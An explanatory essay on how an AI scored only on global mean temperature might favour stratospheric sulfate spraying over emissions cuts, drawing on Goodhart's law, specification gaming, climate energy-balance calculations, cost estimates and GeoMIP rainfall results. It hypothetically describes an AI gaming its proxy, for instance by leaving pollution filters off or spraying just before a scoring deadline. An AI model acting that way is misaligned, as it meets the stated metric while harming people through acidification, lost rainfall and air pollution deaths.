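# Global temperature as an AI's goal, and the pull toward solar geoengineering

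## What it means to give an AI a temperature target

Solar geoengineering is the deliberate cooling of the Earth by reflecting more sunlight back into space. Its most studied form, stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI), would put reflective particles, usually sulfate, into the stratosphere. Climate policy has so far relied mainly on cutting emissions of carbon dioxide and other greenhouse gases. Either method keeps the planet cooler than it would otherwise be, so an artificial intelligence (AI) system told to limit warming could in principle use either, although their other effects on the world would be very different.

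Two very different plans could satisfy the instruction "keep warming below 1.5 °C at the lowest cost", which borrows its limit from the Paris Agreement of 2015. One plan replaces coal and gas power, electrifies cars and heating, and stops the clearing of forests, so that carbon dioxide levels off, and warming with it. The other leaves most of those emissions in place and sends aircraft up to spray sulfur dioxide, in larger amounts each decade as the carbon dioxide builds up. A chart of global temperature might look the same under either plan. Under the aerosol plan, though, the ocean goes on absorbing carbon dioxide and becoming more acidic, and rainfall may shift between regions. The instruction doesn't mention either of these effects.

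### Measuring global mean temperature

Global mean temperature is the average temperature near the Earth's surface, and scientists usually give it as a difference from a pre-industrial baseline. The Royal Statistical Society's *The 1.5°C global mean warming target* describes averaging each month's air and sea temperature readings across the globe, subtracting the long-term mean for a reference period such as 1850–1900, and then smoothing out year-to-year variation to find the trend. Where stations are sparse, a single reading may have to represent a very large area. The science magazine Cosmos gives the example of an island in the middle of the Pacific. Research centres use slightly different methods but get closely overlapping results.

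The IPCC, the United Nations panel that assesses climate science, uses 1850–1900 as its baseline because it is the earliest period with near-global observations. Climate Change Tracker's *Yearly Average Temperature* puts the average for those years at about 13.84 °C, so 1.5 °C of warming corresponds to roughly 15.3 °C. The total rise is uncertain by about 0.1 °C, and the University of East Anglia attributes most of that to thin nineteenth-century records. With warming of about 0.2 °C per decade, this makes the date of crossing any temperature threshold uncertain by around five years.

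The figure also depends on how many years go into the average. Single years swing with natural cycles such as El Niño, a periodic release of heat from the Pacific Ocean. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO, 2026) combined eight datasets and put 2025 at 1.44 °C above the baseline, give or take 0.13 °C. Its *State of the Climate Update for COP31* (2026) gives about 1.47 °C for January to September 2026. With a strong El Niño under way, the European Union's Copernicus climate service considers it almost certain that the full year will exceed 1.5 °C, as 2024 did, according to the Romanian news agency Mediafax (*„Fiecare indicator ne spune aceeași poveste*, 2026). A longer average gives a lower figure. *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Forster, Walsh and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.26 °C for the decade 2016–2025. It also estimates human-caused warming at 1.37 °C for the year 2025,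 rising by 0.27 °C per decade.

Climate scientists judge whether the limit has been breached from temperatures over many years, not from one hot year. Richard Betts of the UK's Met Office, in remarks in Lab Manager, favoured an indicator that spans several years of observations and projections to filter out natural variation. The IPCC's special report on 1.5 °C averaged over 30 years, and its later assessment averaged over 20. Under the 20-year rule, the crossing falls at the midpoint of the period. Scientists quoted in FOX Weather's *Measuring global warming* point out that it could therefore be confirmed only in hindsight. The delay would be about ten years.

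These conventions are part of an AI's goal. The world broke a 1.5 °C limit in 2024 if single years count, but the average of the last ten years is still about a quarter of a degree below it. The averaging period also affects which actions the AI is rewarded for. Scoring it year by year rewards anything that lowers next year's temperature, while the same one-year drop lowers a 20-year average by only a twentieth as much.

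Global mean temperature became the usual summary of climate change because it has risen along with carbon dioxide and many kinds of damage. Forster and colleagues describe the connection as a chain in which emissions raise the concentration of greenhouse gases, this upsets the planet's energy balance, the planet warms, and the warming changes extremes, rainfall and sea level. Measurements along the chain have risen together. Carbon dioxide reached 425.6 parts per million in 2025, 15.6 more than in 2019, and the number of days with marine heatwaves more than tripled between 1991 and 2025. Sea level in 2026 was the highest since satellite measurements began in 1993. John Kennedy, who heads climate information at WMO, told reporters that all the indicators were consistent with one another, Mediafax reported.

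Renwick, a scientist Cosmos interviewed, likens global temperature to body temperature. The comparison can be taken further than he took it, since a drug that lowers a fever may not treat the infection.

### How sulfate particles cool the surface

In most designs for SAI, aircraft would carry sulfur dioxide or another sulfur compound into the stratosphere, where it reacts to form fine droplets of sulfuric acid, called sulfate aerosol. The droplets cool the surface by scattering some sunlight back to space. They can stay up for a year or more because no rain falls through the stratosphere to remove them, and high-altitude winds spread them around the globe. Volcanic eruptions have cooled the planet in the same way. After Mount Pinatubo erupted in 1991, global temperature fell by about 0.5 °C for up to three years. The droplets eventually sink, so a cooling programme would have to keep replacing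 them. Heavier doses also produce larger droplets, which reflect less sunlight per kilogram and fall out sooner.

Aerosols already affect the temperature record by accident. Burning coal and oil releases sulfur as well as carbon dioxide, and the resulting haze in the lower atmosphere reflects some sunlight. Forster and colleagues say the world is now warming as fast as at any time in the instrumental record because greenhouse gas emissions are at an all-time high and aerosol cooling is weakening.

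Climate scientists put gases and aerosols on one scale with the help of radiative forcing, a change in the Earth's energy balance in watts per square metre. Greenhouse gases have a positive forcing, which warms the planet, and sulfate has a negative one. To a first approximation, and once the climate has had time to adjust, warming is proportional to the sum:

ΔT ≈ λ × (F_gases + F_aerosols)

Here ΔT is the warming, the two F terms are the forcings, and λ is the degrees of warming per watt per square metre. A temperature target constrains only the sum of the forcings. A world with 4 watts per square metre from greenhouse gases and −2 from aerosols has the same total forcing as a world with 2 from greenhouse gases and none from aerosols, and so, on this approximation, the same global mean temperature. The first world has far more carbon dioxide in its air and sea. Emissions cuts act at the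 start of the chain from emissions to damage, while SAI acts in the middle, on the energy balance, and leaves the earlier steps unchanged.

### Proxies, Goodhart effects and specification gaming

A proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for what someone really wants. AI designers rely on proxies because an optimiser, a program that searches for the best available option, needs a formula to score outcomes. This formula is called its objective function, and the options it can choose from are its action set.

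*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), an article from the AI company DeepMind, gives an example of a proxy going wrong. A robot arm was supposed to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one. The designers rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face, measured while the arm was not touching the block. Stacking the blocks is fairly difficult, and the arm instead learned to flip the red block over, which put the bottom face on top and earned the reward.

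Krakovna and colleagues call this specification gaming, meaning behaviour that meets the stated objective without achieving the intended outcome. They trace it to how the designers specified the task, not to a flaw in the learning algorithm. Better algorithms can make the problem worse, since they may find intricate loopholes that weaker ones would miss. In the Lego case, the designers could have added conditions, for instance that the red block's top face must be above its bottom face and that the bottom face must line up with the top of the blue block, but it is easy to forget one.

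The same example contains a Goodhart effect, the weakening of the link between a proxy and the real aim once someone optimises the proxy. Specification gaming refers to the behaviour rather than to this weakening. If an arm moves blocks only by lifting them, a high bottom face is good evidence of a lifted block, but training rewarded a movement that raised the bottom face without lifting the block. The effect is often summarised as the rule that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy that a pattern found in past statistics tends to break down once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes".

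*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) puts the idea into simple mathematics. A regulator, meaning any person or system that acts on a metric, has a true goal, G(s), which gives a value to every possible state s of the world. The regulator knows too little to act on G(s) directly, so it uses a proxy, M(s), and accepts every state whose score reaches some threshold c. A temperature target has the same form, except that a state passes by scoring below the threshold. M(s) is the warming in state s, and every state below 1.5 °C passes, whatever its value of G(s). Here G(s) would cover crops, fisheries, coral reefs and everything else that people want a stable climate for.

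Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four types of Goodhart effect:

- Regressional: picking the options with the best scores also picks those in which the proxy's error happens to be flattering, so the winners turn out worse than their scores suggest.
- Extremal: pushing the proxy to extreme values leads into conditions unlike those in which people first observed its relationship to the goal, and there the relationship may no longer hold.
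- Causal: the regulator's own intervention changes how the proxy and the goal are connected, so that the proxy can improve without the goal.
- Adversarial: another agent, with different goals, exploits the regulator's choice of proxy for its own ends.

The types often occur together. Manheim and Garrabrant add that all the types matter more as more power goes into optimising the proxy, which is why they think the subject is especially critical for AI.

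*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which pushing a measure too far is useless for the true goal, from a strong form, in which it makes things worse. The paper proves that the outcome depends on the tail of the distribution of the gap between measure and goal, meaning how likely very large gaps are. If large gaps are common enough, optimising the measure can work against the goal.

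### The argument about aerosols

Applied to the climate, these ideas yield an argument with four premises and a conclusion:

1. The AI's score depends on global mean temperature, and perhaps on cost, but on nothing else about the state of the climate.
2. Aerosols are in its action set.
3. Aerosols improve the score faster, or more cheaply, than emissions cuts do.
4. The score omits important harms. Some of these are remaining harm, the damage from carbon dioxide that cooling does not stop, such as ocean acidification. Others are side effects of the aerosols themselves, such as a shift in rainfall.
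5. Therefore the AI chooses a plan that its designers would reject.

An optimiser that works as intended and has no hostility to people would still choose aerosols if the score, the available actions and the relative speed or cost of the options were as the premises describe. The harms omitted from the score come in later, as the designers' reason for objecting to that choice, so the conclusion is partly a claim about the designers. They would have to care enough about an acidifying ocean or a failed monsoon to reject a plan that did what they had asked.

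That condition matters because an unexpected solution can also be a good one. Krakovna and colleagues place such solutions on a spectrum, with the flipped Lego block at one end and move 37 at the other. The Go program AlphaGo played move 37 in its second game against the champion Lee Sedol, and the move surprised human experts and proved pivotal. Krakovna and colleagues say there is no objective way to tell the good solutions from the bad, because the difference lies in how well the specification matched what its designers wanted. A designer who had considered the ocean and the rainfall, and still wanted the cheapest route to a cooler planet, could regard the aerosol plan as a success.

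## How fast aerosols and emissions cuts lower the temperature, and what they cost

The argument's third premise is that aerosols improve the temperature score faster or more cheaply than emissions cuts do. Nobody has run a large aerosol programme, so the most direct evidence on speed comes from a volcanic eruption.

### The eruption of Mount Pinatubo

Mount Pinatubo, in the Philippines, erupted in June 1991 and put 15 to 20 million tonnes of sulfur dioxide into the stratosphere. The haze formed within weeks, but the surface cooled more slowly because the ocean holds a lot of heat. The cooling peaked at about half a degree in 1992, when the haze was already thinning, and most of it had gone by the mid-1990s.

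At the current rate of 0.27 °C per decade, the world warms by half a degree in a little under two decades. The Pinatubo eruption cooled it by that much in little more than a year. Because the sulfur arrived in one pulse, Pinatubo is better evidence of how quickly the cooling starts and stops than of how much cooling a given tonnage of sulfur would produce if injected every year.

### How soon emissions cuts appear in the temperature record

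Carbon dioxide from human emissions has been building up in the air for more than a century. Even a global phase-out of fossil fuels would only slow the rise and would not remove what is already there, as the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine (LSHTM) explains in *Rapid global switch to renewable energy estimated to save millions of lives*. At first, cutting emissions makes the planet warm only a little less than it otherwise would have, and that difference is hard to measure.

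Samset, Fuglestvedt and Lund (2020), in *Delayed emergence of a global temperature response after emission mitigation*, estimated how long it would take for the effect of emissions cuts on global temperature to become visible. They started from a middling emissions pathway that leads to about 2.4 °C of warming by the end of the century. In a simple climate model, they cut one pollutant at a time from 2020 onwards, either to zero immediately or by 5% a year, and left the others on the original pathway. They then added natural temperature variation from 32 simulations by a much more detailed model to each run. They defined the effect of a cut as visible in the first year when at least two-thirds of the 32 pairs of temperature records, with and without the cut, differed by a statistically significant amount.

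| Pollutant | Visible if zeroed in 2020 | Visible if cut 5% a year | Effect of zeroing on temperature in 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide | 2033 | 2044 | 1.05 °C cooler |
| Methane | 2039 | 2055 | 0.19 °C cooler |
| Black carbon (soot) | 2028 | 2048 | 0.09 °C cooler |
| Sulfur oxides | 2026 | 2050 | 0.13 °C warmer |

If every human source of carbon dioxide had stopped in 2020, which was never possible, the change in temperature would have taken about 13 years to stand out from natural variation. With a fast but imaginable cut of 5% a year, it would take 24 years. Tebaldi and Friedlingstein (2013), in *Delayed detection of climate mitigation benefits*, compared whole emissions pathways and found a similar delay of 25 to 30 years. Samset and colleagues also cite work by Jochem Marotzke, who examined 100 simulations of a world with very strong emissions cuts. In more than a third of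 them, the planet warmed faster between 2021 and 2035 than it had between 2006 and 2020.

Carl Schleussner and his co-authors objected to the test Samset and colleagues used for when a response becomes discernible. They called the results relevant and timely but said they did not support all of the paper's conclusions. Samset and colleagues recommend that, for the coming decades, governments judge progress by emissions and greenhouse gas concentrations, because both respond sooner than temperature.

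How much the delay matters to an AI depends on where its score comes from. If it plans with a climate model, it can simulate the future with and without an emissions cut and measure the difference exactly, however small. If its reward comes from the observed temperature, it has only one history to learn from, and natural variation changes global temperature by around 0.2 °C from year to year. A good policy could easily coincide with a run of hot years. The AI would learn very little about emissions cuts from this reward for a decade or more, but it would notice a cooling as large as the one after Pinatubo's eruption almost at once.

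### The cooling that disappears with pollution

Burning less coal and oil also reduces the sulfur haze that cools the surface (see the bottom row of the table). In *Should we block some sunlight to cool the planet?*, an episode of his podcast Volts, David Roberts (2026) says this pollution masks around 0.5 °C of warming and warns that this warming could return quickly as clean energy replaces fossil fuels. Sulfate falls out of the lower atmosphere within days or weeks, while carbon dioxide stays for decades to centuries, so a rapid phase-out could make the world hotter before it made it cooler.

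Several studies support that worry, at least for extreme cases. *Climate and air-quality benefits of a realistic phase-out of fossil fuels* (Shindell and Smith, 2019) describes an IPCC illustration in which all human emissions stop at once. The temperature rises by about half a degree within a few years, then takes nearly a century to return to its starting level. Other researchers estimated that rapidly removing aerosols alone could raise the rate of warming from 0.2 °C per decade to between 0.4 and 0.8 °C per decade.

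Shindell and Smith argue that people have misread these results as forecasts of what climate policy would do. Christopher Smith told Carbon Brief, for *Cutting air pollution would not cause near-term spike in global warming*, that an instantaneous stop is not "realistic in our complex, interdependent world". He and Shindell took 42 pathways from economic models that limit warming to 1.5 °C. In most of them, emissions of sulfur dioxide and of carbon dioxide from fossil fuels fall by 75–85% by 2050, about as fast as the modellers thought power stations, factories and vehicles could be replaced. Shindell and Smith ran the pathways through a simple climate model, then ran them again with one pollutant's fossil-fuel emissions held at their 2018 level to separate the effects.

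Temperature did not spike in any of the pathways. The world kept warming for at least a decade, but the rate of warming began to fall in the 2020s and by 2040 was less than half its current value. Cutting carbon dioxide and sulfur dioxide together briefly added 0.02 to 0.10 °C of warming, on average across the pathways. With the cuts in methane and other fossil emissions included, the extra warming was at most 0.05 °C. With pessimistic assumptions about both the climate's sensitivity and the strength of aerosol cooling, it reached 0.29 °C.

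Their model has the same physics as the alarming studies, and it also warmed rapidly when they removed all the sulfur at once. The results differ partly because a gradual phase-out gives the slower benefit of lower carbon dioxide time to build up as the sulfate declines. The mix of pollution has also changed. In 1980 the world emitted about one tonne of sulfur for every 100 tonnes of carbon, and by 2019 it emitted about one for every 200, so avoiding a tonne of carbon now removes less cooling.

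This seems the stronger case for realistic phase-outs, though the size of the effect is still uncertain. Samset and colleagues caution that their simple model may miss some of the ways aerosols alter clouds, and they note that four more detailed models produced much more warming when all human-made aerosols disappeared. Both sides agree that cleaning up sulfur while carbon dioxide keeps rising would speed up warming.

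That shared finding means an AI scored on temperature could do harm in a second way, without using aircraft. Filters that remove sulfur from power station smoke raise the temperature, and they do so sooner than almost any other measure lowers it. They also save lives. Andy Haines of LSHTM estimates that a fossil fuel phase-out would prevent around 3.5 million deaths from air pollution a year. An AI with temperature as its only objective and a deadline a few years away would have a reason to leave the filters off.

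### A worked comparison

A simple energy-balance equation makes it possible to compare the two methods directly:

C dT/dt = F − T/λ

T is the change in global temperature, t is time in years and F is the radiative forcing. As before, λ is the degrees of warming per watt per square metre. C is the heat capacity of the surface, which is mostly the upper ocean, and sets how much heat it takes to change the temperature by one degree. The term T/λ is the extra heat that a warmer planet radiates to space (or, for a cooler planet, the heat it saves). If the forcing starts suddenly and then stays constant, the solution is:

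T(t) = λF × (1 − e^(−t/λC))

Suppose C is 8 watt-years per square metre per degree and 1/λ is 1.2 watts per square metre per degree, so λ is about 0.83. The product λC, which determines how fast the temperature responds, is then 6.7 years. A steady aerosol forcing of −1 watt per square metre would eventually cool the planet by 0.83 °C. After five years, the planet would have cooled by 0.44 °C, or 53% of the eventual total.

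The warming caused by carbon dioxide is roughly proportional to the total ever emitted. The IPCC's central estimate is 0.45 °C for every 1,000 billion tonnes. The world emits about 40 billion tonnes a year. Halving that overnight would avoid 100 billion tonnes over five years, and therefore 0.045 °C of warming. The aerosols lower the temperature by about ten times as much in the same period. The 0.045 °C is a slight overestimate, because carbon dioxide takes around a decade to have its full effect on temperature.

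The values chosen for C and λ are reasonable. Samset and colleagues assume that doubling carbon dioxide eventually warms the planet by 3 °C. A doubling adds about 3.7 watts per square metre, which makes λ 0.81. If the warming were 2 °C or 4 °C, the aerosol cooling after five years would be 0.37 °C or 0.47 °C instead of 0.44 °C, so the result isn't very sensitive to this assumption. The value for C corresponds to the top 85 or 90 metres of the ocean. The largest omission is the deep ocean, which would release some heat to a cooling surface. With a typical exchange rate of 0.7 watts per square metre per degree, the five-year cooling drops to about 0.37 °C, which is still eight times the effect of halving emissions.

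### How the scoring date changes the answer

Because the five-year deadline is arbitrary, the table below extends the same calculation past five years. It also adds two cases in which the effort ends after five years, one where spraying stops and one where emissions return to 40 billion tonnes a year. Each entry is the cooling in degrees, compared with a world that keeps emitting 40 billion tonnes a year and never sprays.

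| Years after the start | Aerosols kept up | Emissions halved for good | Aerosols for 5 years only | Emissions halved for 5 years only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.009 | 0.12 | 0.009 |
| 5 | 0.44 | 0.045 | 0.44 | 0.045 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.045 |
| 20 | 0.79 | 0.18 | 0.046 | 0.045 |
| 50 | 0.83 | 0.45 | under 0.001 | 0.045 |
| 100 | 0.83 | 0.90 | under 0.001 | 0.045 |

If both efforts continue, the aerosols lower the temperature more than the emissions cut does for the first 93 years. The cooling from a constant dose of aerosol levels off, while the benefit of lower emissions keeps growing because each year adds another 20 billion tonnes to the total avoided. If both efforts last only five years, the aerosol cooling decays once the spraying stops, and by year 20 it is no larger than the small benefit of the temporary emissions cut, which persists for centuries.

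An AI scored on the temperature in 2031 therefore has a very different problem from one scored on the temperature in 2131. The first has no reason to care what happens after its deadline, including termination shock, the rapid rebound in temperature that would follow if strong spraying stopped suddenly. Scoring it on a 20-year average would not change its choice by much, because the average cooling over the first 20 years is 0.57 °C with aerosols and 0.09 °C with halved emissions. Scoring only the distant future would favour emissions cuts, though an AI scored this way might wait and start spraying shortly before the deadline.

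A temperature limit that applies every year makes the aerosol plan harder to sustain. Carbon dioxide emissions of 40 billion tonnes a year add about 0.018 °C of warming annually. Holding the temperature steady would require the aerosol forcing to grow by around 0.02 watts per square metre every year. It would reach 1 watt per square metre after about 46 years and keep rising for as long as the emissions continued. The particles last only 12 to 18 months, according to Roberts, so each year the programme would also have to replace nearly all of its earlier dose before adding to it.

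### Estimates of the cost

Early engineering studies gave aerosols their reputation for being cheap. Wake Smith, a former airline executive who lectures at Yale, and the economist Gernot Wagner used advice from aerospace companies about a purpose-built aircraft to estimate an average cost of $2 billion to $2.5 billion a year over the first 15 years, as Physics World reported in *Could an anti-global warming atmospheric spraying program really work?* Another team's estimate was as little as $5 billion a year, according to the same magazine's *Geoengineering is 'comparatively inexpensive'*.

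More recent figures are roughly ten times higher, largely because they are for a much bigger programme. Horton, Smith and Keith (2025), in *Who Could Deploy Stratospheric Aerosol Injection*, put a large-scale deployment at tens of billions of dollars a year. They note that major economies could afford this, and possibly the largest corporations and the richest individuals could too. These figures cover only direct costs, not any damage the aerosols might cause.

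Emissions cuts cost far more up front than spraying. In 2022 the IPCC estimated that measures costing $100 a tonne or less, many of them much less, could halve global emissions by 2030. At an illustrative average of $50 a tonne, avoiding 20 billion tonnes a year would cost $1 trillion annually. A century of spraying at $20 billion a year would cost $2 trillion. An AI that minimised only direct spending would choose spraying, even if the cuts averaged $5 a tonne. The comparison changes if the AI's objective also counts other benefits. Shindell and Smith cite estimates that cleaner air from a move to clean energy would be worth trillions of dollars a year in health and productivity.

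Not everyone could deploy aerosols, despite their low price. Harvard's Salata Institute, in *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (2026), reports a researcher's finding that rogue players are unlikely to take control of the Earth's temperature. The 2025 paper by Horton and his co-authors gives detailed reasons for a similar view, based on a programme that would cool the planet by 1 °C by mid-century. According to the abstract, the programme would need a hundred or more specialised aircraft, which only ten states could field. To proceed alone against strong opposition, an actor would also need enough power to withstand pressure from those who objected, and only the United States and China have it.

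Most AI systems would therefore have no practical way to use aerosols. One that advised a small country or a rich individual could recommend spraying them, but its client would struggle to do it.

### Aircraft and uncertain aerosol physics

The aircraft needed to deliver the sulfur don't exist yet. To spread around the globe and stay up for long, the sulfur has to reach an altitude of up to about 20 km, well above where airliners cruise. Wake Smith told Physics World that many studies had wrongly assumed modified existing planes could do the job. A planetary fleet would take many years to develop, according to *The Technical Feasibility and Costs of SAI* by SRM360, an information service on solar geoengineering.

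This delay weakens the claim that aerosols act fastest. Suppose the aircraft take ten years to build, and the world cuts its carbon dioxide emissions by 5% a year in the meantime. After ten years, the cuts have avoided 95 billion tonnes of emissions and about 0.04 °C of warming, while the aerosol programme has produced no cooling. An AI with a five-year deadline would do better with these cuts, or with cuts to soot and methane, which act sooner. If the deadline were even slightly longer than the ten-year wait, aerosols would do better. Spraying that began at full strength in year 11 would cool the planet by 0.12 °C in its first year, compared with 0.05 °C of warming avoided by eleven years of carbon dioxide cuts.

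Spraying near the poles could begin sooner, because the stratosphere starts at a lower altitude there and SRM360 says modified aircraft could reach it. Wake Smith described such a scheme in Harvard Magazine's *Emergency Response to Climate Tipping Points* (2024). Airports such as Stockholm, St Petersburg and Anchorage would have to double in size, and Chile and Argentina would each need a new one, at an additional cost of about $15 billion. The same planes could serve both poles, because each needs shade only during its own summer. Even so, he thought only the largest economies could afford it.

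The amount of cooling per tonne is also uncertain. Roberts's episode with Dakota Gruener, who runs Reflective, a non-profit that has catalogued gaps in research on aerosol injection, reports disagreement by a factor of two on basic aerosol physics. If an error of that size carried through to the forcing, a programme designed for −1 watt per square metre might deliver only half that. The cooling after five years would then be 0.22 °C, still about five times the effect of halving emissions. Adding more sulfur would only partly make up the shortfall, because larger doses cool less per kilogram.

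Some researchers have proposed using solid particles instead of sulfate, hoping for fewer side effects. Hack, McNeill and colleagues (2025), in *Engineering and logistical concerns add practical limitations to stratospheric aerosol injection strategies*, conclude that practical problems leave fewer low-risk ways of using aerosols than the literature suggests, particularly with solids. The Debrief, a science news site, says in its coverage of the study that deployment could cost about ten times as much if solid particles needed ten times as many flights as models assume. That would raise the $20 billion a year used above to $200 billion, which is more than the cost of halving emissions at $5 a tonne but a fifth of the cost at $50.

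## Rainfall when a climate model is held at its temperature target

If aerosols are the fastest and cheapest option, a designer has reason to reject them only if the temperature score omits something important, as the argument's fourth premise claims. Rainfall may be one such omission. In the Geoengineering Model Intercomparison Project (GeoMIP), research groups run the same solar geoengineering experiments in different climate models and compare the results. One experiment, G1, holds the global temperature almost constant while carbon dioxide quadruples, so a temperature score would miss any change in rainfall.

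### The design of experiment G1

Kravitz, Caldeira and colleagues (2013), in *Climate model response from the Geoengineering Model Intercomparison Project (GeoMIP)*, report results from 12 models. Each modelling group started from a stable pre-industrial climate, then quadrupled carbon dioxide and dimmed the Sun at the same time. The dimming had to keep the planet's energy balance within 0.1 watts per square metre of its pre-industrial value, averaged over the first ten years. This required reducing sunlight by 3.5% to 5.0%, depending on the model, and the Sun stayed equally dim for the rest of the 50-year run. For comparison, the groups also simulated an unchanged pre-industrial climate and one with quadrupled carbon dioxide and no dimming.

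G1 is evidence about the state of the climate once reflected sunlight alone has met a temperature target. The modellers could adjust only the amount of dimming, not emissions, so the experiment did not test whether an optimiser would prefer aerosols to emissions cuts.

Dimming the Sun is also a simplification. Models differ in how they treat sulfate, but they can all dim the Sun the same way. Dimming cools the surface in much the same pattern as a thick layer of sulfate would, but it leaves out the heating of the stratosphere that sulfate causes and the resulting changes in winds and ozone.

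G1 came very close to its temperature target. On average, the planet was 0.03 °C warmer than in pre-industrial times with the dimming and about 5 °C warmer without it, according to figures for each model in *The hydrological impact of geoengineering in the Geoengineering Model Intercomparison Project (GeoMIP)* (Tilmes, Fasullo and colleagues, 2013). Eleven of the 12 models ended within 0.3 °C of the target. Although carbon dioxide stood at 1,139 parts per million, more than two and a half times today's level, an AI judged on global mean temperature would still have scored almost perfectly.

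The global average combined tropics that were 0.3 °C cooler than in pre-industrial times with polar regions that were 0.8 °C warmer. This happens because dimming the sun by a fixed percentage removes the most energy where sunlight is strongest and none from a pole in its dark winter, while carbon dioxide traps heat more evenly. These errors are small compared with the warming that the dimming prevented. The Arctic was 1.0 °C too warm in G1, compared with 10.5 °C without the dimming, and the dimming prevented 97% of the loss of sea ice there.

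### How much rain the models lost

Rainfall did not return to its old level. Global rainfall was 4.5% lower than in the pre-industrial climate, and it fell in all 12 models, by between 2.0% and 6.4%. Tilmes and colleagues also examined summer rainfall over land in the monsoon regions, where a large share of the world's rain falls:

| Region | Quadrupled carbon dioxide alone | Quadrupled carbon dioxide with dimming |
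|---|---|---|
| Whole globe, all year | +6.9% | −4.5% |
| East Asian monsoon | about +10% | −6% |
| Indian monsoon | about +10% | −2% (not significant) |
| North American monsoon | −7% | −7% |

Monsoon rainfall also decreased by 6% in South America and 5% in southern Africa, and did not change in Australia. Outside the tropics, rainfall decreased most over land between 45° and 65° north, a band that includes much of Europe, Russia and Canada. It dropped by 7% there, mostly in summer. Estimates for a single region vary a lot between models. For northern mid-latitude land, Tilmes and colleagues found maximum reductions ranging from 1% to 16%, depending on the model.

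Kravitz and colleagues measured how much of the original climate change remained after the dimming. For each grid cell on the map, they squared the difference between G1 and the pre-industrial climate. They averaged these values over the globe, took the square root, and divided the result by the same quantity for the world without dimming. The ratio would be zero if the dimming had restored every place exactly, and one if the remaining changes were as large as those it was supposed to remove. It was 0.09 for temperature and 0.45 for rainfall. Judged by temperature alone, the dimming would therefore have seemed to undo about nine-tenths of the change, even though nearly half of the change in rainfall remained.

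A later generation of models produced the same result. *Comparing different generations of idealized solar geoengineering simulations* (Kravitz, MacMartin and colleagues, 2021) covers seven newer models and 13 older ones. The newer models tend to warm more for a given amount of carbon dioxide, yet both groups needed an average dimming of 4.14%, and their changes in temperature and the water cycle were statistically indistinguishable. The fall in rainfall is therefore unlikely to be a quirk of one model, although the two generations aren't fully independent because many newer models inherit some code from older ones.

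### Why rainfall falls when the temperature does not

Over a year, global rainfall equals global evaporation. Evaporation takes energy, so total rainfall depends on how much energy is available at the surface. Bala, Duffy and Taylor (2008), in *Impact of geoengineering schemes on the global hydrological cycle*, used this to explain why dimming sunlight reduces global rainfall. They ran a single model with doubled carbon dioxide, with 1.8% less sunlight, and with both.

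Once the climate has settled, any change in the energy reaching the surface must equal the change in the energy leaving it:

F + R = L + H

F is the direct effect of the dimming and the extra carbon dioxide on radiation at the surface. R is the further change in radiation as the climate warms or cools. L is the change in the heat that evaporation carries away, and H is the change in the heat that warms the air directly.

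1. Dimming takes sunlight away mainly from the surface. In the model, this made F about −3 watts per square metre.
2. Carbon dioxide traps heat mainly in the air above. It added only a few tenths of a watt at the surface, so F came to about −2.5 with both changes in place.
3. Because the temperature stayed the same, so did most of what determines R, including water vapour and clouds. R was therefore close to zero.
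4. L and H together had to fall by about 2.5 watts per square metre. Evaporation normally carries away about five times as much heat as direct warming of the air does, so most of the reduction came from evaporation, and rainfall fell with it.

The same result follows from the energy budget of the atmosphere. Air loses heat by radiation, and water vapour replaces much of that heat when it condenses into rain. Extra carbon dioxide warms the air directly, so less heat from condensation is enough to balance the loss. It also makes the lower atmosphere more stable, which weakens the rising currents that produce tropical rain. Weaker evaporation and weaker condensation describe the same change, so adding them together would count it twice.

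In the simulations without dimming, this effect appears only briefly. Tilmes and colleagues describe a drop in rainfall in the first months after carbon dioxide quadruples, before the surface has had time to warm. As the planet warms, rainfall rises by 2.0% to 3.5% per degree, which soon more than offsets the drop. In G1 the planet doesn't warm, so the initial drop persists. Models with a larger initial drop also tended to lose more rain in G1, with a correlation of 0.88 after Tilmes and colleagues excluded the one model that missed its temperature target. This is good evidence that the two reductions have the same cause.

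Plants add to the drying over land. They take in carbon dioxide and lose water through the same small pores in their leaves. When carbon dioxide is plentiful, the pores open less widely, so the plants release less water into the air. Evaporation in G1 fell by about 10% over land but only 3% over the ocean. When Tilmes and colleagues switched off the response of the pores in one model, most of the early fall in evaporation over land disappeared. Dimming cannot reverse this effect, because it depends on carbon dioxide.

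Bala and colleagues cite some real-world evidence from an observational study of the Pinatubo eruption, which found that rainfall over land decreased substantially afterward and river flow into the ocean fell by a record amount. However, the planet also cooled after the eruption, which would have reduced rainfall anyway, so the eruption does not isolate the effect seen in G1.

### Why one amount of dimming cannot restore both

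In the model that Bala and colleagues used, global rainfall changes by 1.5% for each degree of warming from carbon dioxide, but by 2.4% for each degree of cooling from dimming. Let C be the warming that the carbon dioxide would cause alone and S the cooling from the dimming, both in degrees. The overall changes in temperature (T) and rainfall (P, in per cent) are then roughly:

T = C − S

P = 1.5C − 2.4S

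To bring the temperature back to normal, S must equal C. Rainfall then changes by −0.9C, which is zero only if C is zero, meaning there is no extra carbon dioxide. Kravitz and colleagues found this trade-off between temperature and rainfall in every GeoMIP model.

A designer could still choose a compromise between no dimming and full dimming. The table below gives estimates for the model used by Bala and colleagues (with doubled carbon dioxide) and for the average of the 12 models in G1 (with quadrupled carbon dioxide), assuming that temperature and rainfall change in a straight line between the two extremes.

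| Share of full dimming | Warming left, doubled CO2 | Rainfall, doubled CO2 | Warming left, quadrupled CO2 | Rainfall, quadrupled CO2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4 °C | +3.7% | 5.0 °C | +6.9% |
| 50% | 1.2 °C | +1.0% | 2.5 °C | +1.2% |
| 61% | 0.9 °C | +0.4% | 1.9 °C | 0% |
| 69% | 0.8 °C | 0% | 1.5 °C | −1.0% |
| 100% | 0 °C | −1.7% | 0 °C | −4.5% |

An optimiser aiming only for the pre-industrial temperature would choose the bottom row. If its target were global rainfall instead, it would stop at 61% or 69% of full dimming and leave the planet warmer. The right stopping point for rainfall is also hard to know in advance. Across the 12 models, the same calculation gives results from 21% to 79%, although ten of them fall between 49% and 77%.

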